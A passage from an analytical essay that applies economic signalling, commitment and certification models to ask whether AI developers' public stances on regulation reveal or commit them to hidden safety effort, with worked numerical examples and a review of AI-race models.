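| Increase in the law's chance of passing | Careful developer | Careless developer | Who takes the stance |
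|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 76.5 | 73 | Both |
| 10 percentage points | 72 | 37 | Only the careful one |
| 60 percentage points | 47 | −163 | Neither |

The stance distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one only if it raises the law's chance of passing by between 6.25 and 50 percentage points. A small developer probably cannot influence a legislature that much. Endorsing a bill that is certain to fail, or certain to pass, is no worse for a careless developer than for a careful one. An audience should therefore learn more from a stance that could change whether a law passes.

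Sincerity is another type a position might reveal. In Kartik and McAfee's *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition*, some candidates have character, meaning they announce the policy they believe in even if it hurts their chances of winning. The rest announce whatever gives them the best chance of winning. Voters value character but cannot see it. If every candidate without character stood at the median, any candidate standing just beside it would prove his sincerity and win. Some candidates without character therefore move away from the median to imitate the sincere ones.

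They do so until the median voter is indifferent among all the positions they take. Positions farther from her own have to be stronger evidence of character, since otherwise she would reject them. For example, suppose half of all candidates have character and their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The median voter is at 0.5, dislikes a policy by its squared distance from her own, and values character at 0.64. She then believes a candidate at 0.5 has character with probability 39%, and a candidate at either end with probability 78%.

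An extreme position can be good evidence of a candidate's sincerity without helping the candidate win. Candidates without character win at least as often as those with it, because they avoid any position too extreme to be elected. If the voter cared less about character, the most extreme candidates would lose even though she was certain they were sincere.

Kartik and McAfee also apply their theory to the Belgian liberals, an example they take from Carrillo and Castanheira. In their account, the party adopted the majority's preferred policies from a public poll in 1994 and lost, then won in 1999 with a less centrist platform. That account fits badly with the party's radical programme of 1995 and its softer image of 1999. The case is a weak test of either commitment or sincerity, because the same party has served as an example of both, with its platforms described in nearly opposite ways.

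Being sincere about regulation is also different from working carefully on safeguards. An earlier model by Steven Callander, which Kartik and McAfee summarize, comes closer to the safety case because it links sincerity to effort. Candidates who care about policy work hard if elected, those who care only about office do not, and voters try to tell them apart by their platforms. Applied to developers, the model would assume that leaders with strong views on regulation also spend more on safety. This is plausible for leaders who want strict rules because they fear their own products, but less so for a company that opposes all regulation, even though its stance may be just as sincere.

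### Effort first, position second

In a variant of Carrillo and Castanheira's game, candidates learn their quality before taking a position. The position can no longer commit them to effort, which they have already made, but it can signal their quality.

Suppose candidates with good platforms take the extreme position and those with bad ones stay at the centre. If the press is silent, the voter picks an extremist over a moderate, because only good candidates stand at the extreme. A bad candidate would therefore gain from copying them if the press stayed silent, but if it exposed him, he would lose even to another bad candidate at the centre, whose position is more popular. A good candidate risks less at the extreme because he beats any bad rival whether or not the press reports. This difference in risk provides the single crossing that unpopularity alone could not.

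If a fraction g of candidates are good, this pattern is stable when the reveal probability p lies between 1/(2 − g) and 1/(1 + g). If p is lower, exposure is too rare to deter the bad candidates, and if p is higher, a good candidate would rather stand at the centre and let the press report his quality. If one candidate in five is good, p must be between 0.56 and 0.83. If more than half are good, no value of p makes the pattern stable.

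The signal also affects effort if candidates know it will be available. A good platform now adds one half to a candidate's chance of winning whether or not the press reports, compared with p/2 when both candidates must stand at the centre. With the quadratic costs of the previous section (α = 1.5), a position cost of 0.1 and a reveal probability of 0.7, each candidate's expected quality rises from 0.233 to 0.333. The voter's expected value rises from 0.36 to 0.50, even though she dislikes the positions good candidates take.

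This is better for the voter than the commitment equilibrium, where both candidates take extreme positions and neither works harder. Here the candidates work harder because they expect credit for good work even when the press reports nothing. But this requires the voter to understand the signal. If the voter thinks badly of anyone who takes an extreme position, both candidates stay at the centre, which is also an equilibrium.

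The variant suits AI developers better in one respect, because safeguards usually keep their value when a company changes its policy position. A developer that had already built its safeguards would not need to commit to a policy position to give itself a reason to build them. It would have to know that they were sound, however, and developers are often unsure of this. One that overestimated its safeguards would, in good faith, send the same signal as one whose safeguards were sound.

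### Sunk costs, tied hands and reputation

James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs by mobilizing troops, since the money is spent whatever happens next, or tie his hands by making a public threat, since he is penalized only if he fails to carry it out. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal in equilibrium, and on average they do better by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war.

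The position cost of a stance is already sunk when the developer chooses its effort, as in the single-customer example. A sunk cost may reveal the developer's type if single crossing holds, but it does not change what the developer finds worth doing afterwards.

A developer is also somewhat committed to its stance, because reversing it is embarrassing. Kartik and McAfee note that voters may think a candidate who moves toward the median lacks character, which encourages candidates to keep their positions. Similar pressure would make a developer less likely to abandon an extreme stance before the audience chooses. But a developer can keep its stance for years and still neglect its safeguards.

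A public stance commits a developer to effort only if it makes poor safeguards more damaging to the developer than they would otherwise be. Carrillo and Castanheira's extremist meets this requirement because he loses when there is a tie. A charge of hypocrisy might have the same effect on a developer. If skipping an effort saves 20 and outsiders catch it one time in ten, only a loss of more than 200 deters the developer. A silent developer that would lose 100 therefore skips the effort, while one that has campaigned for mandatory testing and would lose 250 makes it. The argument depends on outsiders punishing the campaigner more heavily, which they may not do.

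Even cheap talk can be informative when speakers care about their reputations. Kartik and Van Weelden find that informative cheap talk in elections can make voters better or worse off, with more scope for gains when politicians care more about reputation.

Reputation can support hidden effort even if a company takes no public position. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Customers keep paying a trusted company more than its costs until they discover that it has cheated, so the future profits it expects act as a bond that it loses if caught.

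In a version of the opening example with repeated sales, a trusted developer that makes the effort earns 62 a year, and a distrusted one that makes none earns 52, so trust is worth 10 a year. If the developer values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, the future value of that trust is 90. Skipping the effort once saves 20, so making it is profitable if customers would have at least a 22% chance of discovering its absence. In the single sale, the reveal probability had to exceed two-thirds.

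An unpopular stance makes this bond smaller. With a position cost of 5, the developer earns 57 a year while customers trust it, and if caught it can drop the stance and earn 52. Future trust is then worth only 45, and the necessary probability of discovery doubles to 44%. To strengthen the bond, the stance would have to raise the chance of discovery or the penalty enough to offset this. It might attract employees who would speak up about poor safeguards, or journalists who enjoy exposing hypocrites. Without such an effect, a developer that relies on its reputation has more reason to make an effort when its stance is popular.

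### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company may also support strict rules to gain an advantage over its competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more.

Suppose two developers offer equally good models and each spends 30 to serve a customer. Competition drives the price down to 30, and neither makes a profit. A new rule then adds 5 to one developer's costs per customer and 15 to the other's. The first can now charge just under 45 while spending 35, so it gains almost 10 per customer from a rule that raises its own costs. It has a reason to campaign for the rule no matter how careless it is about safety.

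This also weakens the case for treating support for regulation as a signal of type. Supporting regulation costs a developer little if its compliance costs are low, but they may be low because it has a large legal department or enough customers to spread a fixed cost over, rather than because it already has good safeguards.

A useful test is how a developer responds to a rule that would cost it more than its rivals, such as a testing requirement for models above a size that only it has reached. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would oppose this rule or ask for a lower threshold. That motive would not easily explain support for the rule, but a careful developer might still support it to reveal its type.

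We would have to observe a developer's hidden effort over time to tell whether its stance is a commitment, a way to burden rivals, or a signal of its type. If the stance is a commitment, effort should rise after the developer takes it, exceed what the law requires, and fall if the developer drops it. A developer that only wants to burden its rivals has no reason to exceed the legal requirement, or to do anything before the law takes effect. A developer that is signalling its type would have been making the effort before it took the stance.

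Whether a company favors strict rules or opposes all rules is weaker evidence, because either position can work as a commitment as long as the audience dislikes it. A company may ask for strict rules to raise its rivals' costs, but that motive does not explain why a company would campaign against all rules when its customers want some.

### When a stance supports an inference about hidden effort

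The conditions depend partly on whether the stance commits the developer or reveals its type. An audience has reason to infer more effort from a stance if:

- It sometimes learns how good the safeguards are before it chooses, and would switch developers over what it learns.
- The developer does not profit from the stance by burdening its rivals.
- For commitment, poor safeguards cost the developer more once it has taken the stance, a rival keeps to the position the audience prefers, and the developer cannot easily retreat before the audience chooses.
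- For signalling, the stance is more expensive for careless developers than for careful ones, and developers know which they are.

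## How incomplete outside checks change commitment and signalling in theory

The effect of better outside information depends on whether a stance serves as a commitment or as a signal of type. An extreme position works as a commitment only if there is some risk of exposure, and it helps a competitor only when the probability of exposure is intermediate. A stance can work as a signal even if nobody ever inspects the developers. Outside checks can then substitute for the signal, because a careful developer that expects a good verdict has less reason to take an unpopular stance.

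### Grades as a substitute for costly signals

Suppose that careful and careless developers are equally common and that being believed careful is worth 1. Taking a certain stance lowers a careful developer's payoff by 0.4 and a careless one's by 1. If only careful developers take it, the audience can tell the two apart, and a careful developer ends up with 0.6. A careless developer gains nothing by copying them, because it would lose 1 to gain 1. If nobody takes the stance, the audience gives every developer an even chance of being careful, which is worth 0.5.

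Now suppose an outside evaluator publishes a grade that is right 90% of the time. If nobody takes the stance, the audience assigns a probability of 0.9 that a developer with a good grade is careful, and 0.1 that one with a bad grade is. On average, the audience will then assign a careful developer a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of being careful.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
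|---|---|---|
| Only careful developers take the stance | 0.60 | 0 |
| Nobody takes it, no grade | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nobody takes it, 90% accurate grade | 0.82 | 0.18 |

With these costs, a careful developer prefers to rely on the grade rather than take the public stance if the grade is right more than about 72% of the time.

This comparison of payoffs does not prove an equilibrium, but silence is one in this example. Even if the audience took the stance as proof of care, a careful developer would gain only 0.18 from it, less than its cost of 0.4, and a careless one would gain 0.82 at a cost of 1. Separation is also an equilibrium. If the audience treats silence as proof of carelessness, no grade will change that belief, so careful developers have to keep taking the stance.

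Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, choose between such outcomes by restricting what an audience may reasonably believe after an unexpected action. They find that types do not separate if the grade is informative enough relative to the difference in their signalling costs.

To see why, suppose the stance in the example can have any strength, at a proportional cost, and a developer takes a slightly milder stance than the audience expects. A careless developer saves 2.5 times as much by doing this as a careful one. But if the audience becomes slightly less sure that the developer is careful, the doubt harms a careless developer about eight times as much, because it will probably get a bad grade that adds to the doubt. A careful developer will therefore accept more doubt than a careless one in return for a milder stance. An audience that understands this should attribute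 the milder stance to a careful developer, so separation breaks down. With these costs, that happens once the grade is right more than about 76% of the time.

The outcome that replaces separation depends on the audience's prior beliefs. With two types, Daley and Green predict that both behave alike if the audience already thinks a good type is likely enough, and otherwise separate only partly. This removes an oddity of the older theory, in which a good type signals just as heavily even if the audience is already 99.9% sure that it is good. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Importance of Grades* (2010), an account of an earlier version of the paper, uses car warranties as an example. Honda offered a less generous warranty than Hyundai, although reviewers rated the two companies' latest models about equally. Green's explanation is that Honda's reputation had already reassured buyers.

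The audience may end up knowing less if a grade replaces the stance. In the example, it identifies every developer correctly when careful ones take the stance, but the grade is wrong for one developer in ten. Daley, Green and Vanasco (2020), in *Security Design with Ratings*, find a similar trade-off in finance, where an issuer can show confidence in a security by keeping part of it. Informative ratings reduce this costly retention but can make prices less informative.

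In some markets, signalling is possible only because a grade is expected. *Dynamic signaling and market breakdown*, by Kremer and Skrzypacz, studies a seller who can delay a sale at some cost but cannot commit in advance to how long to wait. If the market expects a public grade, the seller can signal quality by waiting for it. When the grade is noisy, all trade stops just before publication. A developer could send this kind of signal by holding back a release until evaluators have reported. Taking a policy position does not send it, because the position does not delay the sale.

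### Why the best developers may stay quiet

When there are more than two types of sender, the best may avoid a signal that medium ones send. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?* and illustrate it with a job interview. Weak, medium and strong candidates are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer. Medium and strong candidates have good school grades, which they can mention without losing anything, but weak ones would have to lie. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises strong candidates, never praises weak ones, and praises medium ones half the time.

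Suppose the employer believes that only medium candidates mention their grades. A medium candidate then gets 700 by mentioning them. If she kept quiet, she would pass for strong or weak depending on the boss, and would get 650 on average. A strong candidate gets 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning her grades, so she keeps quiet. Keeping quiet is still better for her if the boss misjudges strong and weak candidates a quarter of the time, because she can then expect 712.5.

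If developers behave like this, those with middling safeguards have the most reason to take an extreme, costly stance, while those with the best safeguards rely on evaluators to confirm their quality. Such a stance would then be evidence that a developer's safeguards are better than the worst but not among the best. Both the best and the worst developers would tend to stay silent, so the audience would learn little from silence until it had seen the evaluations.

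Feltovich and colleagues point out that removing the outside information can improve the audience's estimates. Suppose the three types are equally common and the boss is wrong a quarter of the time. The employer's root-mean-square error is about 177, because the quiet candidates include both the strongest and the weakest. Without the boss's opinion, strong candidates would mention their grades too. If lying cost weak candidates more than 400, they would stay quiet, and the error would fall to about 82.

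Some evidence suggests that organizations behave this way. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, studies restaurants in Maricopa County that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and among A-grade restaurants, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The paper considers other explanations but favours a mixture of signalling and countersignalling. However, the restaurants were withholding a favourable grade, which is different from declining to take an unpopular position.

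### Extreme positions that invite scrutiny

A public stance may also change how closely outsiders investigate whoever takes it. Bandyopadhyay, Chatterjee and Roy (2020), in *Extremist platforms*, model a voter who knows the incumbent's quality but not the challenger's. The challenger knows his own quality and cannot change it, and the voter can pay a news outlet to investigate him.

News is worth most to the voter when she is undecided, because it rarely changes her vote if she would elect the challenger anyway or if his position is so unpopular that she would almost certainly reject him. A good challenger wants an investigation, so he moves away from the voter's preferred policy until she can hardly choose between him and the incumbent. She then pays more for news, and the outlet investigates harder.

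For example, suppose the incumbent is worth 0.4 to the voter. A challenger is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad, minus the distance between his policy and the one the voter prefers. Three in ten potential challengers are good. In the equilibrium that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues select, every good challenger runs at a distance of 0.1. Three-sevenths of the bad ones copy them, and the rest stay out because running is expensive. Half of those who run are therefore good, so a challenger is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as the incumbent. If the cost of coverage is half the square of the probability that it reveals whether the challenger is good, the outlet chooses a probability of 0.25. It would have chosen 0.20 if the same challengers had stood at the voter's preferred policy.

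Good and bad challengers give up the same amount by taking the stance, so it does not meet Spence's single-crossing condition. Good challengers benefit because the stance attracts an investigation that helps them and harms bad ones. This again requires that the outlet discover the truth sometimes but not always. If it always did, bad challengers would never run and there would be nothing to investigate. If it never did, good challengers would have no reason to attract its attention.

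If coverage does not respond to positions, the theory also stops giving a specific prediction, because many different positions are then equilibria, sometimes including the one the voter prefers. Evaluators who test every large model in the same way, for example, would not scrutinize a developer more because of its stance. The mechanism works only if customers, journalists or governments look more closely at a developer because of what it advocates. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite some evidence that the press reacts this way. McCluskey and Kim studied 208 political groups in 118 American newspapers and found that groups with more polarized opinions appeared earlier in articles and in more paragraphs. This is a correlation, and more prominent mentions do not necessarily mean closer investigation.

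Attracting scrutiny could in principle strengthen a reputation for hidden effort, but only if the increase in scrutiny were large. In the earlier example of repeated sales, an unpopular stance doubled the minimum chance of discovery needed to make effort worthwhile. Raising scrutiny by a quarter, as the challenger does here, would fall well short of offsetting that.

### Who decides how much is revealed

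A press that decided how much to investigate based on what it could earn might collect too much information, which could harm the voter. In the worked example of Carrillo and Castanheira's game, both candidates stay at the centre when the reveal probability is 0.17, and the voter's expected value is 0.066. At 0.18, both take extreme positions and her expected value drops to −0.030. It doesn't recover until the reveal probability reaches about 0.38. Yet once the candidates have taken their positions, she would pay as much for news about two equally good extremists as about two equally good moderates, so a press that depends on her payments has no reason to stop at 0.17.

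A certifier paid by the companies it rates may prefer to reveal very little. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) describes a result by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier discloses almost nothing when quality is fixed. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If the certifier gives everyone the same certificate, buyers pay 0.5 for a certified product and assume a seller without a certificate has quality 0. Every seller will then pay a fee of up to 0.5. If the certifier published exact quality, its best fee would be 0.25 and only the better half of sellers would pay it, so it would earn a quarter as much.

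When effort is hidden, however, a certificate that everyone receives gives nobody a reason to make an effort. In the single-customer example, the customer would still pay 52 for a certified model, and the certificate would be worthless to the developer, so the certifier must reveal something to charge a fee. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), a monopoly certifier raises quality, but not to the level buyers would get if they could observe it themselves. The certifier can achieve its best result with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure, so vague published results do not prove that an evaluator has given up on encouraging effort.

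Coarse results can encourage more effort than exact ones. Suppose quality e is worth e to buyers and costs the seller e²/2. If the certifier publishes e exactly, the seller stops at 1, where a little more quality costs as much as it earns. If the certifier announces only whether e has reached 1.9, a seller who passes earns 1.9 at a cost of 1.805 and one who fails earns nothing, so the seller supplies 1.9. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, simple schemes such as pass-fail rules are optimal when quality depends on hidden effort. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that pass-fail results can also give the public more information than exact scores, because sellers of middling quality are more willing to apply for certification.

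A pass mark makes mediocre work worthless. In Carrillo and Castanheira's model, an extremist achieves the same effect by taking a position that loses ties, but the audience then has to accept a policy it dislikes. A pass mark avoids this, so where an evaluator can set and enforce a demanding standard, a developer has less need of an extreme position to make its effort credible.

But the evaluator must be honest. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that less precise ratings make a certifier harder to bribe, because they limit how much companies can profitably offer. A certifier that cares enough about its future business can remain trustworthy while disclosing everything, but one that cares somewhat less has to give less precise ratings.

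Competition can instead increase disclosure. In *Signaling Design* (2025), schools choose how closely to monitor their students' effort, and employers see the results. Schools that compete for able students monitor more informatively, which makes students work harder on tasks that are useful only as signals. Developers who chose among competing evaluators might face similar pressure to work harder. The extra effort would be wasteful if it only improved test results, but not if it made models safer.

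### Effort for the test, and silence under audit

Outside checks seldom cover everything that matters. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which others can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards can be better overall.

Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours and divides them equally between hazards that evaluators test for and hazards that they don't. Once customers start choosing developers by published test results, only the hours spent on tested hazards bring in business. The developer moves its staff to those hazards, and its test results improve. But its models may become less safe if either kind of hazard could cause a serious accident. The AI vendor that Burnat and Davidson describe responds to its regulator in much the same way.

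*Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (2022) studies business schools that bar students from showing their grades to employers. These students put about 4.9% less effort into each course than comparable students elsewhere and took part in more extracurricular activities. Some of their effort therefore shifted towards what employers could see, although the change was small. Gottlieb and Smetters (2011) found in *Grade Non-Disclosure* that such policies are concentrated in highly ranked programmes, so the effect might differ at less prestigious schools.

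An extreme public position works as a commitment by making a good verdict from outside checks more valuable to the developer, which raises its effort on safety. If the verdict covers only part of safety, the position also gives the developer a stronger reason to neglect the rest.

Checks can also reduce what developers say about themselves. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models companies that publish good environmental news and hide bad news. In the model, an activist who threatens to expose this may cause a company to publish nothing instead of both the good and the bad news.

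Suppose a developer has tested its model for two dangers and got one good result and one bad one. Customers do not know whether it has run any tests. They pay 75 if it publishes only the good result, 60 if it publishes both, and 65 if it stays silent, since many silent developers have not tested. Outsiders catch a selective report 30% of the time. If being caught costs the developer 30, a selective report earns it 75 − 9 = 66 on average, so it publishes only the good result. If being caught costs it 60, a selective report earns only 57 on average, so it stays silent.

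A developer that has campaigned for mandatory testing probably has more to lose from being caught. The previous section suggested that a charge of hypocrisy could make such a developer work harder. Here the same charge makes it say less, so outsiders have less information about its effort. The problem largely disappears if customers know that the developer has run the tests, because they will then suspect that a silent developer is hiding something. Once staying silent earns the developer less than 60, its best choice is to publish both results.

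### Commitments that outsiders see imperfectly

Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a small chance of error in observing a commitment can destroy its value. Suppose the customer in the original example sees a report on whether the developer made the effort, and the report is right 99% of the time. If the customer is certain that the developer makes the effort, it will dismiss a bad report as a mistake and pay 82 anyway. The developer can then skip the effort and save the 20. Certain effort is therefore not an equilibrium, although it would be if the report were never wrong.

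Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that commitment keeps nearly all its value if the leader can be slightly unpredictable. The example has an equilibrium in which the developer makes the effort about 98% of the time. A bad report now gives the customer a real reason for doubt, so the customer pays about 62 after a bad report and nearly 82 after a good one. The developer's expected profit is 61.8, compared with 62 if the report were perfect. Giovanni Maggi added in 1999 that noisy observation need not destroy commitment when the leader also has private information, because the follower is then already unsure what the leader will do and can learn from watching.

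These replies make Bagwell's result seem less serious in practice, since no customer is fully certain of what a developer does. The problem is also milder when a report concerns the safeguards themselves. In the example, safeguards are unsound three times in ten even when the developer makes the effort, so a customer who is certain of the effort should still take a bad report seriously. A test that judges the safeguards correctly 95% of the time adds about 23 to the price that a developer making the effort can expect, which covers the cost of 20. A test that is right 90% of the time adds only 18, which is less than the cost.

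The strength of a commitment can also be hidden. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies people who offer a contract and may later break it, when only they know how much they would lose by breaking it. In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, and an investor decides how much to lend. A borrower who doesn't repay loses her assets. If the investor knows her assets are worth 0.75, she can credibly offer 50% and gains 0.25. If he knows they are worth 0.24, she can credibly offer only 20% and gains 0.16.

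When the investor cannot see the assets, the richer borrower loses her advantage. If the investor took an offer of 50% as proof of wealth, the poorer borrower would make the same offer, receive the larger loan, default, and gain 0.76. Li shows that both borrowers end up with 0.16, the same payoff as if everyone knew they were poor. The proof uses the Intuitive Criterion, which assumes that the investor does not attribute an unexpected offer to someone who could only lose by making it.

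A charge of hypocrisy might work like the borrower's assets. In the previous section's example, a developer made the effort only if it would lose more than 200 by being caught. Suppose some developers that campaign for mandatory testing would lose 250 and others only 100, and customers cannot tell them apart. If Li's logic carries over, customers will treat them all as if they would lose 100, and campaigning will not earn trust even for those that would lose 250. The analogy is loose, because a stance is not a contract with the customer. Li also notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion about hidden commitment power.

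In Li's model, outside information helps only by ruling out the weakest possibility. If the example includes a third borrower with assets of 0.39, those assets would support a rate of 30% and a gain of 0.21. Each borrower gets terms that suit the weakest member of her group, so a rating that identifies the poorest lets the other two gain 0.21 each. A rating that identifies only the richest gives her 0.25 and leaves the other two at 0.16. For developers, this would favour evaluations that identify those with the least to lose from neglecting safety, rather than awards for the most committed.

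## What models of AI competition say about one developer's commitment

Carrillo and Castanheira wrote about candidates and voters, so applying their model to AI developers' policy statements is an inference. How far it holds depends on which features of an election have a counterpart in the AI market. Economists and computer scientists have also modelled AI competition directly, but most of their models are about how a commitment affects rival developers rather than the audience's trust, which is the focus of the electoral model.

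### From candidates to developers

| In the election | In the AI market | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Developer | Both want an audience to choose them and can invest out of its sight | More than two developers compete, and several can succeed at once |
| Voter | Customer or government | Both choose partly on trust | Customers can buy from several developers and switch later |
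| Position | Policy stance | Everybody sees it | Customers do not buy the policy, and the stance may change the law for everyone |
| Quality of the platform | Soundness of the safeguards | Hidden effort makes a good result more likely | A failure at any developer may harm people who chose another |
| Press | Evaluator | Both sometimes reveal quality before the audience chooses | Evaluators examine developers one at a time and usually need their cooperation |

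A government that picks a single supplier is the closest match to the decisive voter, because only one company can win and officials may well hold a company's politics against it.

An ordinary customer fits the voter's role in the electoral model less well. A voter who elects a flat-tax candidate gets a flat tax, but a customer who buys from a developer that campaigns for a slowdown gets the same model as before. The customer loses something only if it dislikes paying for the campaign or if the developer also slows its own releases. If the campaign succeeds, the law slows every developer, so the customer can't avoid the slowdown by buying from a rival. The extremist in the electoral model worked harder because voters who otherwise rated the candidates equally chose his opponent over his position. A developer doesn't have that reason to work harder if its customers face the same policy whichever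 developer they buy from.

The commitment is also weaker when the market has several winners. Suppose that when two developers turn out to have equally good safeguards, 60% of customers choose the moderate and 40% the extremist, instead of all choosing the moderate. With the costs of the earlier worked example (α = 1.5) and a reveal probability of 0.4, the gap between the developers' expected qualities falls from 0.183 to 0.039. The gap exceeds a position cost of 0.1 only if the moderate takes more than about 76% of customers in a tie. A third competitor shrank the gap by a similar amount.

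A disaster caused by a careless developer can harm even customers who avoid that developer, whereas a voter who rejects a badly prepared candidate is safe from his platform. If preventing a disaster requires both developers to have sound safeguards, safety depends on the probability that both have them. In the worked example, this probability is 1.8% when both competitors stand at the centre and 1.7% when one moves to an extreme, because the moderate cuts back enough to outweigh the extremist's additional effort.

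A stance that can change the law offers a kind of commitment that the electoral model lacks. In the single-customer example, a test that reveals the truth half the time makes the safety effort worth 15 to the developer, less than its cost of 20. Suppose the developer campaigns for a law that would fine it 100 for unsound safeguards. The effort makes unsound safeguards 50 percentage points less likely, so it becomes worth another 5 for every 10 percentage points the campaign adds to the law's chance of passing. A campaign that adds more than 10 points therefore gives the developer a reason to make the effort, even if the stance is popular. But few developers have that much influence, and the law would have to take effect in time and be enforced by inspectors who can recognize unsound safeguards.

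### Why a commitment might slow rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each developer divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. When more developers share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises.

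According to a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three authors work, if one developer in this race convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

To see why, suppose a developer's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total speed. If two developers both run at speed 10, one more unit of speed raises a developer's chance from 50% to 52.4%. If one slows to 2, the same unit raises the other's chance from 83.3% to 84.6%, about half as much. The faster developer would therefore give up less of its chance of winning by spending the resources for that unit on safety instead.

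This commitment is aimed at rivals. It would work even if customers never heard of it, but only if rivals believed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat commitment devices as one of several policies that can improve welfare in some environments, along with industry consolidation, resource regulation and cautious public entry into the race. The credibility of the commitment is thus an assumption. A public stance would not make it credible, because rivals cannot tell from a developer's testimony in favour of regulation how the developer divides its computing power.

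Developers may race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this happens once the number of developers passes a critical level. A developer that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result, a "suicide region," from a model of investment under uncertainty. It also finds that well-designed private liability, which makes developers pay for harm they cause, deters unsafe deployment.

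Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this that developers may call for industry-wide rules because such rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. For example, suppose two developers each earn 60 if both are careful and 40 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 80 and the careful one earns 20. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 40. A law that forced both to be careful would raise each developer's earnings to 60.

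Such a developer could sincerely campaign for the law while neglecting its own safeguards, and an audience that inferred hidden safety effort from the campaign would be wrong. The developer's motive differs from that of raising rivals' costs, because it gains even if the law burdens everyone equally.

### How much one developer can achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between one developer's restraint and a rule that binds all developers. In the model, three developers pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but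 a catastrophe at any of the three destroys all their future profits.

Racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. The outcomes differ this much because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but gets the full improvement in its odds of winning.

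Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and works out how the other two respond:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer holds back | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

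The rivals do slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect. But a developer that almost stops its own capability research achieves only about a quarter of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to every developer.

A small amount of restraint can even make rivals hurry. When one developer slows, each of the others has a better chance at the prize. This gives it more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With several rivals still close behind, though, each month of speed also wins it more of the odds than before. Let Π be the prize, B the value that every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, and N the number of developers. Near the point where all race equally, the rivals slow down only if

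Π/B > N(N − 2)

This always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B; with four, more than eight times; and with five, more than fifteen times. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so a slight slowdown by one would not change what the others do. An argument for unilateral restraint that works for two developers can therefore fail for four.

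These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgment rather than a measurement. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also assumes, rather than shows, that the restrained developer keeps its word. Developers would break a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule, since each would gain by speeding up again.

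Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety at 5%, so the three developers do not choose their safety effort. When he sets the share at 25% for all three, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Any device that makes hidden safety effort credible may have the same problem, because a developer that remains free to choose its speed may use part of the added safety to go faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to have little effect on the race. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

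### When restraint enforces itself

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers without assuming that either can commit. Each chooses how fast to advance at every moment and can react to the other. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the developers' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced developer exceeds that level, a disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible. Pacing means advancing no faster than the safe level rises.

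Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the edge of safety as good or bad as it actually is. There are two thresholds:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either developer would do better by racing.
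- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium. The leader gains from slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.
- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

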